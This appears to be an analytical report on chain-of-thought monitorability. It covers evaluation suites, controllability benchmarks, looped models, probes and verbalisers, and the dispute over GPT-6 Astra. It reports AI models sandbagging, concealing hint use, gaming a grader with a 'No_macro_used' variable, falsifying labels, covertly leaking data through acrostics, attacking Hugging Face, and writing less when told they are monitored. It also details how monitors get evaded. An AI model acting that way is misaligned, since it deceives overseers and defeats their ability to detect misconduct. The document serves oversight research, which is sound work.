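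This correction removed an apparent decline in the score for detecting sandbagging during a large reinforcement learning run at OpenAI. From about step 600 onwards, too few problems met the new rules, and a reading of the transcripts suggested that many of the wrong answers were honest mistakes. The model had largely stopped sandbagging, so there was little left to detect. An assessor who sees a falling score should first check how many real cases remain.

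### What the suite found before Astra

The models of 2025 were fairly easy to monitor. GPT-5 Thinking, used as the monitor, caught much more from the written reasoning alone than from the actions and answers alone, and more from longer reasoning than from shorter reasoning. But OpenAI found very low monitorability on a test of whether models reveal that they are flattering the user. The suite also detected the drop in monitorability when the researchers deliberately trained models in ways that made their reasoning less informative.

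Follow-up questions also helped the monitor. After a model had answered, the researchers asked it questions such as whether it had used a hint, and gave the monitor the reasoning the model wrote before replying. This reasoning was more informative than the reply. OpenAI calls these results preliminary.

More text does not always help a monitor. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute in which one OpenAI model checked another for security violations. The monitor missed 19% of the transcripts that contained a violation when it saw only the record of actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's system card does not give the number of transcripts or explain the result. The institute warned that models from the same family may share blind spots. A persuasive justification in the text could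 also mislead a monitor. Developers should therefore publish results for each scope of text shown to the monitor, and for monitors from more than one family.

The suite is also limited because each evaluation covers one kind of behaviour, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Exame describes an OpenAI study from November 2026 in which six models wrote, in 57% to 84% of attempts at one test, that they suspected they were being evaluated. In real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, the figure was 5% to 24%.

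### CoT-Control

A monitor can also fail because a model deliberately shapes its text. The CoT-Control benchmark measures CoT controllability, which is how well a model can change the form or content of its written reasoning when told to. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes more than 13,000 tasks, each combining a problem from an existing test with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to write only in lowercase letters, avoid a certain word or add a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of attempts in which the model complies.

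None of the 13 models in the original study was good at following instructions about its own reasoning. OpenAI reports that current frontier models followed them in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a higher maximum from the same research, 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, perhaps because OpenAI no longer counted that older model as current. The models followed similar instructions about their final answers in 38% to 69% of cases, so they understood what to do. GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the term "XOR" but used it, noted the mistake in its reasoning and then used it four more times.

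Several factors affected the score:

- Larger open-weight models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, although the effect levelled off.
- Models had less control when they reasoned for longer.
- Reinforcement learning on mathematics cut the score of one 7-billion-parameter model, a version of OLMo 3, to less than a tenth.
- Telling models that somebody was monitoring them raised their scores by up to four percentage points.

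Models also controlled their written reasoning slightly better on easy problems. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, a summary of the same study, suggests that models can solve these problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves them free to write whatever they are told to. This links controllability to how well a model can solve problems without a chain of thought. If a design lets a model solve harder problems internally, more of its text becomes optional and therefore easier to manipulate.

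Scores stayed very low through early 2026 and then rose. The Decoder reports 0.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 0.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, on reasoning of 10,000 characters. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking and 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, on reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, and then 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra. The Decoder's figures are not directly comparable with the 1.7% and 16.1%, because shorter texts are easier to control. But GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol were tested on the same length range, and the rise between them came before the model that drew attention to recurrent depth.

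A high score shows that a model can follow instructions about its reasoning, but not that it would hide a plan of its own. To do that, the model would have to decide what to leave out and still complete the task. OpenAI treats the benchmark as an early warning and says that a low score doesn't guarantee that a model's reasoning can be monitored, since training can make reasoning less informative in other ways.

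### Why architecture is hard to isolate

When a new model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, its architecture is only one possible cause. Developers usually change several things at once, and each can affect the model's written reasoning.

A larger model does more computation for each token, so it may not need to write down steps that a smaller one would. To study this, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100, then gave them all the same reinforcement learning tasks. At equal ability, smaller models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor, although they cost more to run. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend well. Variation between training runs can evidently be large enough to look like an effect of design.

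Reinforcement learning can make a model easier or harder to monitor through its written reasoning. It teaches the model to use that reasoning, but pressure to be brief can remove useful steps. In two large training runs that OpenAI examined in 2025, monitorability rose early and then changed little.

Training data may also be a cause. A model may learn habits from text that other models wrote, or learn from public discussions that developers read its reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* raises the second possibility in response to OpenAI's explanation of the decline in Astra. OpenAI attributes the decline to greater capability and denies that architecture caused it, but the post objects that OpenAI did not consider changes in the pretraining data.

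Later training can also reverse a loss of monitorability without any change to the architecture. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker, Anwar et al., 2026) describes a method that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its own output. The method improved monitorability in three models that had deliberately been made harder to monitor, one by training to shorten its reasoning, one by training against a monitor, and one by fine-tuning on artificial documents. A finished model can therefore score well even if its architecture reduced monitorability, because later training may have made up for the loss.

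### OpenAI's study of the model lifecycle

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) examines together how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-written data affect no-CoT capability and CoT controllability, two indirect measures of monitorability. According to Inc. Russia, it covers models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. Its authors include Pachocki and Tomek Korbak, the lead author of the 2025 joint paper, who worked on the new study while at OpenAI.

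No-CoT capability rose with better pretraining and with some changes of architecture. The study measures pretraining by perplexity, which describes how uncertain a model is about the next token:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Models with lower perplexity before fine-tuning were better at reasoning without writing out the steps.

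draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence for the same relationship and argues that changes of architecture can add to the effect. A developer that improves its predictions by any means, including more data or more parameters, should then expect some loss of monitorability. This supports OpenAI's view that capability is a large part of the problem, but it also means that architecture can matter in two ways. A loop may help a model predict text better, which improves unwritten reasoning in general, and it may help with unwritten reasoning beyond what the lower perplexity would explain.

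Controllability rose with reinforcement learning and with model-written data. CoT-Control seems to contradict the finding on reinforcement learning, because it reported that such training sharply reduced controllability. That result came from a small model trained only on mathematics, whereas frontier developers train on many kinds of task, some of which reward following instructions closely. OpenAI says only that reinforcement learning *can* increase controllability, so the effect probably depends on what the training rewards.

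The paper calls both measures imperfect. A model with high no-CoT capability could skip its written reasoning but may still write it out of habit, and a model that can control what it writes may never use that control against a monitor. Inc. Russia reports that models with more control over their text were no better at evading monitoring in separate tests, which weakens the case for using controllability scores to measure evasion. The paper still concludes from the two measures together that models will become harder to monitor as developers make them smarter.

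The study shows that architecture can increase unwritten reasoning. Because it tracks the two indirect measures, it does not by itself show how many more cases of misconduct a monitor would miss after a given change in architecture.

### Comparing like with like

The cleanest way to measure that, as with no-CoT scores, is to train two models that differ only in the design feature and run the monitorability suite on both. The tester still has to decide how large the ordinary model should be. Schwethelm and colleagues found that a looped model can predict text as well as a somewhat larger ordinary model but take as much compute to train as a much larger one. Matching the models on perplexity would show how the loop itself affects monitorability, while matching them on training compute would show what a developer with a fixed budget gains or loses by choosing the loop.

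The tester should also measure both models before and after reinforcement learning. The g-mean² scores below are invented.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Looped | 0.79 | 0.66 |

Before reinforcement learning, the loop makes almost no difference, and reinforcement learning barely affects the ordinary model. Together they cause a large drop, because training has moved reasoning into the loop. A developer who tested only before reinforcement learning would miss the problem, and one who tested only the finished looped model might blame the training alone. Each of the four results should come from several training runs, since a difference of a few points between single runs could be chance.

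### Experiments on looped models

Few published looped models reason well enough for such tests. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) tests the reasoning versions of the two Ouro models (1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters), comparing each with itself at four, six and eight loops. Each model's parameters and training stay the same across loop counts, which removes most confounding causes.

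The eight tasks came from MonitorBench, an existing set of monitorability tests. In five of them, the prompt included the correct answer as the user's guess, and the monitor had to determine whether the model relied on it. In the other three, the prompt added a condition that should affect the answer. The researchers ran each task normally and in two stress tests that told the model to hide the influence. They scored the results with the ratio from the hint example above, capped at 100%. Unlike g-mean², this score does not penalise false alarms.

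In the stress tests, more loops lowered the score on three of the eight tasks. The table shows the smaller Ouro model's results in the stress test that simply told it to conceal the influence.

| Task | Four loops | Eight loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

The larger model also became harder to monitor on these tasks. On the other five tasks, the score based on written reasoning stayed fairly stable. In one logic puzzle, passages in the reasoning that referred to the user's guess fell from 22 with four loops to 6 with six and none with eight.

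Wang and colleagues checked two simpler explanations for the changes in the score, that the models wrote less or that their accuracy changed. Neither changes in reasoning length nor changes in the share of correct answers correlated significantly with changes in the score. The reasoning didn't get consistently shorter, and in the stress test shown above, the smaller model was right 66.7% of the time with four loops and 67.2% with eight.

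The text may have changed because the model was working outside its normal range, rather than because it reasoned more inside the loop. Six and eight loops are more than Ouro had in training, and its accuracy on hard problems drops with the extra loops. Its accuracy stayed stable in the stress tests, but this is only partly reassuring because the prompt already contained the correct answer or a helpful condition. Testing fewer than four loops would have helped, but with two loops the model repeated itself too often on hard tasks.

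The second concern is that chance may have affected the results. The researchers ran each question four times and kept those on which the hint seemed to help. This resembles a procedure that Guan and colleagues replaced because it was too noisy even with 30 attempts. Wang and colleagues reduced the problem by keeping only questions on which the hint seemed to help at all three loop counts. The 36-point drop on the logic task is also large, although that task had only 50 questions.

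In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues compared the two-loop Nanbeige model with six ordinary models. The table gives average scores over the eight tasks when the models were prompted to conceal the influence.

| Model | Similar to Nanbeige in | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | – | 78.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Parameters | 76.9% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Parameters | 66.2% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Stored layers | 69.4% |
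| GPT-OSS-20B | Stored layers | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Effective layers | 79.3% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Effective layers | 75.4% |

The looped model was at least as easy to monitor as most of the others. Without the instruction to conceal, it had the highest average, at 81.4%, against 67.2% to 76.9% for the ordinary models. This fits the earlier argument that a modest loop resembles added layers. But the models also differ in their training data, later training and ability, so training that happened to produce more open reasoning could hide a harmful effect of the loop.

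A September 2026 post by Nick Kuhn, evhu and Alek Westover was less reassuring. They found that, in one setting, deep recurrent models were less robustly monitorable than ordinary models with a chain of thought. Wang and colleagues cite the post as early work on the effect of looping through post-training, whereas they tested models that other developers had already trained. The two results are compatible, since one concerns deep recurrence and the other includes a model with only two loops. Kuhn, evhu and Westover's finding should count as evidence that deep recurrence can weaken monitoring, with the caveat that it comes from one setting.

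### From small models to frontier models

These experiments make it plausible that extra loops can reduce the information a monitor gets, even when the parameters and the length of the text stay the same. They don't provide a usable estimate of how large the effect would be in a frontier model.

Looping could have a larger effect in a frontier model, because its developer would train it to use its loops and then apply far more reinforcement learning, giving it more opportunity to move reasoning out of the text. Small models are also poor at concealment. The instruction to conceal lowered the Nanbeige model's average by less than three points, so the test gives little evidence about whether looping would help a model that conceals well. Sol's and Astra's scores on CoT-Control suggest that frontier models are now much better at controlling their written reasoning.

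The effect could also be smaller, or absent in the cases that matter most. Wang and colleagues left out the agent and programming tests because these were too hard for the available looped models. A model can use a hint with little reasoning and easily leave it unmentioned, but sabotage over many steps may still require written planning, even in a looped model. The good result for Nanbeige and the bad results for Ouro therefore don't establish whether the written reasoning of a frontier model with more loops would expose misconduct.

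A developer with a looped frontier model can narrow this gap without training a second model. If the model can run with different numbers of loops, the developer can repeat the Ouro experiment with agent tasks, keeping the number of loops within the range used in training and making enough attempts to rule out chance. If the score falls as the loops increase, the extra computation is the likely cause, because everything else about the model is the same. An unchanged score would be weaker evidence, since training with the loop may already have changed how the model writes at every setting, which only a comparison with a model trained without the loop could reveal.

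## Reading the hidden state when there is no text

When a model reasons without writing text, a developer can still record the vectors that carry the reasoning. Three kinds of tool can help interpret them. A probe looks for one property that researchers choose in advance, the logit lens translates a vector into tokens, and a trained verbaliser describes a vector in sentences. Such a tool could replace written reasoning only if it revealed misconduct about as reliably.

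### How the tools work

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal vectors. The simplest kind computes

score = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the vector, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. To build a probe for reliance on hints, researchers collect vectors from answers that did and did not depend on a hint, then adjust w and b until the scores separate the two groups. The finished probe costs almost nothing to run, but it can answer only that one question. Somebody who reads a chain of thought may also notice misconduct that nobody had thought to look for.

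Researchers usually grade probes by AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The logit lens needs no training. It takes a vector from inside the model and applies the step that normally turns the last layer's output into a score for every token:

token scores = norm(h) · W_U

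Here norm rescales the vector and W_U is the matrix the model uses to score possible next tokens. The highest-scoring tokens are a rough translation of the vector. This works only if the vector resembles the ones the model produces just before it writes. Even then, a plan may not correspond to any single token.

Verbalisers can express more. Anthropic's version, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe, consists of two networks made from copies of the model under study. One receives a vector and writes a description of it. The other sees only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training makes the rebuilt vector ĥ as close as possible to the original:

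loss = ‖h − ĥ‖²

A good reconstruction means that the description contains much of the information in the vector. Nothing in the loss requires the description to be readable, however, and the two networks could develop a private code. Some early runs did produce garbled text while their reconstructions improved. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both networks on summaries of ordinary text. They then measured the result as

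explained variance = 1 − (reconstruction error ÷ error from always guessing the average vector)

The finished verbalisers scored 0.6 to 0.8. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in their ordinary meaning.

### Decoding continuous thoughts

The most encouraging results on latent reasoning come from small models doing school arithmetic. Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied the logit lens to Coconut and CODI models, kept the ten most likely tokens for each vector, and searched those tokens for a complete correct solution with its steps in order. In one problem, a woman solves 3 crosswords that take 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus that take 5 minutes each. The vectors translated into 3 and 10, then 30, then 5 and 8, then 40, then 70.

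Across four models, the search found a correct solution in the vectors for 65% to 93% of the correctly answered questions, provided that numbers from the question counted as available. As a control, the researchers searched the same vectors for solutions to other problems with the same number of steps. Even the best of five such solutions was found only 2% to 8% of the time, so the lens was not simply producing enough numbers to match any solution.

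An overseer usually doesn't have the solution in advance, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe developed a second method. They took the top number for each vector as the result of a step and searched for a calculation that would produce it. To check the guess, they changed a number in the question and tested whether the decoded result changed accordingly. For the GPT-2 version of Coconut, the method found a verified solution for 93% of right answers when at least one of three such changes had to work, and for 67% when all three had to. The rate was up to 49 percentage points lower for the larger Llama version. It also fell sharply on wrong answers, where an explanation would be especially useful.

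Both training methods start from written solutions, which probably explains why the vectors resemble written steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the lens may fail on models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining, such as the full-bandwidth transformer.

### Decoding the loop in Huginn

Huginn, the looped model that Geiping and colleagues built, was not trained to compress written solutions into its loop. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) made it answer arithmetic problems such as (9 + 8) × 2 immediately and decoded the vectors from each layer of the loop. They used the logit lens and the coda lens, a variant that first passes the vector through the model's two final layers.

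The two lenses gave conflicting results. In the loop's fourth layer, the logit lens produced words such as "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens produced digits from the same vector. In the first layer, the logit lens produced digits and the coda lens produced mostly general words such as "answer". An assessor who tried only one lens on one layer could have concluded either that the loop was readable or that it was meaningless.

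Lu and colleagues then took the most readable combinations and examined 67 sums that Huginn had answered correctly. For 2 × 3 + 1, a step-by-step calculation should make the intermediate result, 6, likely before the final result, 7. Instead, both rose quickly in the first few loops, with the final result ahead. In most examples, the two swapped places around the sixth loop. The researchers suggest that the model may have been revising its answer, but did not investigate further.

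BlueDot Impact's *Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer*, a 30-hour project that covered only a few examples, found one such revision. When Huginn added 732 and 359, its top guess for the third digit changed from 0 to 9 between loops 22 and 23, which gave the correct answer, 1,091. The coda lens can therefore show when an answer improves, but not how the model improved it.

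Huginn is a poor test of whether latent steps can be decoded, because it rarely reasons successfully without writing out its steps. It solved 19% of the simple sums, and on GSM8K it never exceeded 5%, however many loops it ran. When it wrote out its steps, it scored 25% to 38% on GSM8K, depending on how strictly the researchers matched answers. There may therefore have been few latent steps to find, though Lu and colleagues do not rule out that their lenses missed some latent reasoning.

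### Detecting the influence of a hint

To oversee a model, a monitor has to detect behaviour as well as arithmetic. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared four versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. One wrote out its reasoning, one answered directly, one used CODI, and one used SIM-CoT, a variant of CODI that also trains a decoder to turn each vector back into the written step it replaces.

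Every prompt that the monitors judged included a hint, which was the correct answer presented as the user's guess. The researchers also ran each question without the hint, and counted an answer as reliant on it if the model gave the hinted answer only when the hint was present. Some of the models ignored hints at first, so the researchers trained all four to use them. They saved copies during training, which let them compare models that relied on hints at different rates.

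Ferreira and colleagues applied their probe to the vectors at the answer. The table gives the probe's average AUROC on its training data set, then its score on a similar data set not used in training. The first figure is calculated from the second and the change they report.

| Model | Mathematics | Everyday questions |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 0.91 → 0.91 | 0.81 → 0.76 |
| No reasoning | 0.91 → 0.90 | 0.94 → 0.88 |
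| CODI | 0.90 → 0.87 | 0.91 → 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.78 → 0.53 |

They also trained a language model as a monitor to judge the text. On mathematics, it scored 0.92 when it could read written reasoning and 0.81 when it saw only CODI's answers. Adding a logit-lens translation of CODI's vectors raised the second score to 0.89. On everyday questions, the monitor scored lower on the model that wrote out its reasoning (0.68) than on CODI's answers alone (0.78).

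The difference between the tasks comes from contradictions in the text. In mathematics, the model's last written step disagreed with its answer 79% of the time when it relied on a hint (it might work out 80 and then answer 60), but only 4% of the time when it didn't. Everyday questions leave more room for a plausible justification, and the reasoning failed to mention the chosen option in only 26% of the hint-reliant cases. When the researchers replaced the reasoning in those cases with text from an unrelated question, the monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

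Ferreira and colleagues conclude that latent reasoning is not necessarily harder to monitor, and that the task and the monitor's access to the model's internals matter more. Their results support this for their setup, but don't show that the probe could read latent reasoning, because it worked at least as well on the model that did no reasoning. The hint was always correct, so a hint-reliant answer was one the model would have got wrong without it. In the copies that followed the hint more than 90% of the time, the probe could therefore score well largely by predicting which questions were too hard for the model, which is much easier than detecting a plan.

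The study also shows that these tools can be unreliable on new material. On unfamiliar everyday questions, the SIM-CoT probe did barely better than guessing, and SIM-CoT's own decoder produced the same uninformative pattern, beginning with "People", for every vector.

Ferreira and colleagues cite one experiment closer to real misconduct. Ramjee (2026) used a Coconut-style model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that causes misaligned reasoning. A probe on the model's continuous thoughts detected that reasoning even when the answer looked harmless.

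### Perfect scores from the prompt alone

A probe can also score well by detecting something in the prompt. In *When Depth Adds Nothing*, a paper listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, Fatima used reinforcement learning to train a looped model with 2.3 million parameters. Some prompts leaked information that the model could exploit to earn its reward. Probes trained at every loop depth achieved an AUROC of 1.0, which might suggest that the exploit was visible throughout the model's hidden reasoning.

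The control probes, which Fatima had specified in advance, also scored 1.0. One set used the model from before reinforcement learning, when it could not yet have learned the exploit. Another used only the input vectors, before any loop had run. A single yes-or-no value for whether the prompt contained the leak scored 0.99. The original probes could have scored perfectly just by detecting the leak, so their scores gave no evidence about what the model did with it.

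Fatima concludes that the loop added no useful information for monitoring this kind of exploit, and that every study of this type should include a baseline on the input. Loops may still contain more information in other cases. The model was about 1,500 times smaller than Huginn, and Fatima identifies three other kinds of exploit for which probes at particular depths should help. Ferreira and colleagues avoided this flaw by putting a hint in every prompt, so that detecting a hint could not by itself raise the probe's score.

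### Verbalisers on frontier models

Anthropic has used its verbaliser to examine Claude models before release. In one training transcript, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro against its instructions and added a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". The model's written reasoning did not mention a grader, but the verbaliser's descriptions presented the variable as a trick to mislead one.

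The tool can also reveal problems nobody has asked about. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect, and then find, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in its original language.

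One test had a known answer because researchers had deliberately trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. An AI auditor had to find the cause of the model's odd behaviour. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that the auditor succeeded in 12% of runs when it had the verbaliser but no access to the training data, while auditors with only conversation or an older interpretability tool almost never did. A verbaliser trained on a later layer described some of the individual biases but never the scoring system behind them.

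The verbaliser's reports that a model suspects it is being tested can't be checked against a known answer. The researchers therefore rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, which should reduce suspicion, and the verbaliser then reported the same amount or less. On 10 of 16 evaluations, it found suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those 10 the model never wrote about it. In a control set of 50 real programming sessions, the verbaliser flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations.

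On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, however, the verbaliser found suspicion of being tested less often than the model expressed it in writing, partly because the researchers examined only 50 tokens from each long response. But the verbaliser found no suspicion even in the vectors right next to a written remark about being tested.

The descriptions also contain made-up claims. The Decoder reports that about 64% of claims about general topics were accurate, compared with 24% of specific details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise looking for themes that recur over several tokens and confirming them by other means. In one check, they edited a description, turned it back into a vector and used the difference to steer the model. About half the time, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" changed the rhyme Claude was planning, which suggests that the description captured something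 the model used.

In all these cases, auditors could also read what the model had written, so the verbaliser only supplemented the text. Using it to replace the text would be harder. A single description can run to hundreds of tokens, so describing every vector could take far more tokens than a latent design was meant to save. In a looped model, the assessor would also have to choose which loops to examine.

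### Checks for a substitute

The table sets out four checks for a tool that a developer proposes as a substitute for written reasoning.

| Check | What to ask for | Evidence on latent reasoning so far |
|---|---|---|
| Control baselines | For a probe, its score on the input alone, on the model before it learned the behaviour, and on a model that does not reason. For a decoder, how often it finds solutions to unrelated problems | Met for decoding arithmetic, not for detecting misconduct |
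| Known ground truth | Cases in which the right answer comes from a source other than the tool | Met for arithmetic and hints in small models, with one reported test on planted misconduct |
| Transfer to new tasks | Results on tasks and behaviours that the tool did not train on | Mostly met for hints in mathematics, not for everyday questions |
| Frontier scale | Results on a large model that does much of its reasoning without writing | Not met |

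A tool that passes all four checks may still stop working under training pressure. Ferreira and colleagues cite research in which models learned to evade probes on their internal vectors, and they leave open whether latent reasoning would still reveal reliance on hints after reinforcement learning. A developer who offers such a tool as a condition for approval should therefore repeat the checks on the finished model.

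The most direct comparison would use a model that can solve the same tasks either in writing or in vectors, as some of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's small models can. The tester would plant the same misconduct in both modes, give one monitor the text and the other the tool's output, and count the cases each monitor misses when both are set to the same false-alarm rate.

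## The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, together with test results showing that monitors learn less from its written reasoning than from that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company has not described the model's architecture. Outsiders know about the design mainly from one unnamed source and a short reply by OpenAI's chief scientist.

### The report and OpenAI's reply

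On 1 September, the technology publication The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth. According to Hashim, its source was an anonymous person "with knowledge of Astra's development". The source said the technique improved the model's performance but would make it and similar models reveal less of their thinking. The report added that this was not necessarily a significant problem in Astra. The larger worry was that developers might take the technique much further.

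Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, answered within hours. He wrote that the depth of the computation graph (the network of steps a model carries out) for OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He acknowledged that chain-of-thought monitoring was becoming less reliable, but said the reasons did not depend on architecture. *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he also promised more details of the architecture later.

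Pachocki neither confirmed nor denied that Astra loops its layers. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred him back to Pachocki's post. Kahn writes that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of the looped design, which would confirm it, but Pachocki doesn't mention loops in the words Kahn quotes. Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that it would be a dark day when a frontier developer trained a large "recurrent (or otherwise unmonitorable)" model, and that this day had not come. He may have meant a model that passes vectors from token to token, in which case his statement doesn't rule out a modest loop.

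OpenAI's later publications, the system card and the summary of the November study of the model lifecycle, both refer to "architectural changes" without specifying them. The press report that Astra uses recurrent depth is plausible, and OpenAI has not denied it, but it remains unconfirmed.

### Alarm over the precedent

The report caused alarm partly because OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July, and investigators had reconstructed what happened largely from the agents' written reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who took part in the investigation, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He inferred from the report that Astra's loop was limited and that the model still relied on written reasoning. He mainly feared that developers would extend the technique until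 models reasoned almost entirely in vectors.

Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, similarly argued that if OpenAI pushed the technique further, it could choose to increase the recurrence massively, which would destroy CoT monitoring. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, first reacted with an expletive. After Pachocki replied, Kokotajlo thanked him for keeping the depth low but urged him to help set an industry-wide standard, because other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was not too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, but considered the risk of models gradually moving to many loops very serious.

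OpenAI's researchers shared part of this concern. Pachocki said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". His colleague Micah Carroll denied that OpenAI was using neuralese and warned that competitors might abandon monitorability because they falsely believed OpenAI was using it. Pachocki, Greenblatt, Shlegeris and Kokotajlo had all signed the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues. They agreed that readable reasoning was worth protecting, but the critics had no way to check how far OpenAI had moved away from it.

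### What a factor of two implies

If GPT-4 passed its vectors through 100 layers before each token, then by Pachocki's statement Astra would have between 50 and 200 effective layers. A model with 200 effective layers could have 100 layers that run twice or 200 different layers that run once, so the number of effective layers doesn't show whether Astra has a loop.

A doubling of depth since GPT-4 would not be unusual. Astra came out three and a half years after GPT-4, and Redwood Research estimates that depth doubles in about that time through ordinary growth in model size. A developer could therefore have reached twice GPT-4's depth without looping any layers, or by using a loop and storing fewer layers to keep the total down. Either way, an observer would see written tokens about as often, relative to the length of the computation, as with an ordinary 2026 model.

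How reassuring the figure is depends on what Pachocki counted. If he meant the longest path that passes through no readable text, his statement rules out the most worrying designs, because a model that feeds its vectors back from token to token soon exceeds twice GPT-4's depth. But if he counted only the layers that run before each token, Astra could stay within the limit and still pass results from one token to the next without writing them as text. OpenAI could clear this up by saying how it counted depth and confirming that no late-layer vectors reach earlier layers on a later token.

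The statement is also less useful for explaining Astra's test results because it uses GPT-4 as the reference, while the results compare Astra with Sol. Two models whose depths are each within a factor of two of GPT-4's can differ from each other by a factor of four. Outsiders therefore don't know whether OpenAI added depth between Sol and Astra, or how much.

Astra could also have become much better at reasoning without writing while its depth hardly changed.

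### What the system card reports

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability. The company's researchers ran Guan and colleagues' evaluation suite with Sol as the monitor. At most reasoning lengths, the monitor did worse on Astra's chain of thought than on Sol's. It also generally did worse on Astra when it saw both the reasoning and the actions, but better when it saw only the actions.

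Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less and was more likely to write little or nothing. When the researchers compared longer texts of equal length, the gap largely closed on three tests, including one with impossible programming tasks. It remained on a test of destructive actions and on a test of whether a patient's stated opinion sways the model's answer to a health question. On both, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning justified them in a way that seemed independent of that change.

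Astra's better actions-only result is partly misleading. In one test, both models covertly leaked the same confidential figures, but Astra scored better because it hid them less well. It usually put them in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics and image captions.

The table compares the two models on other tests in the system card, some by outside organisations.

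| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Followed instructions about its reasoning, texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Followed instructions about its reasoning (UK AI Security Institute) | 48% | 93% |
| No-CoT time horizon on mathematics (UK AI Security Institute) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Deliberate underperformance that a CoT-only monitor caught, after an instruction to evade it (OpenAI) | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |
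| Falsified labels in a simulated research task (Apollo Research) | 36% of runs | 0.17% of runs |

In one example from the first test, the researchers asked Astra about a historical official and told it to think about anything else while reasoning. Its reasoning described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, but Astra still gave the right answer.

The UK AI Security Institute could generally understand Astra's raw reasoning, although it was more compressed and contained more unclear phrases than earlier models' reasoning. The institute did not test whether Astra evades monitors.

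### Telling the model that somebody is watching

OpenAI used a honeypot, a decoy system that the model should leave alone, to test how Astra reacts to being monitored. Astra rarely attacked the honeypot unprompted, so the researchers told it to attack. When they didn't mention monitoring, the CoT-only monitor detected every successful attack.

The researchers then told Astra that a monitor could see its reasoning but not its tool calls. They did not ask Astra to hide anything, yet the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. Astra wrote much less, and some successful attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained no written reasoning. Explicitly instructing Astra to evade the monitor lowered detection further. A second monitor, which could also see the actions, still caught every attack.

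This is evidence that Astra sometimes adapts to oversight without being told to, but the setting was artificial. The researchers had ordered the attack and told the model exactly what the monitor couldn't see. In a different test, on questions about dangerous knowledge, a simple notice about monitoring made little difference.

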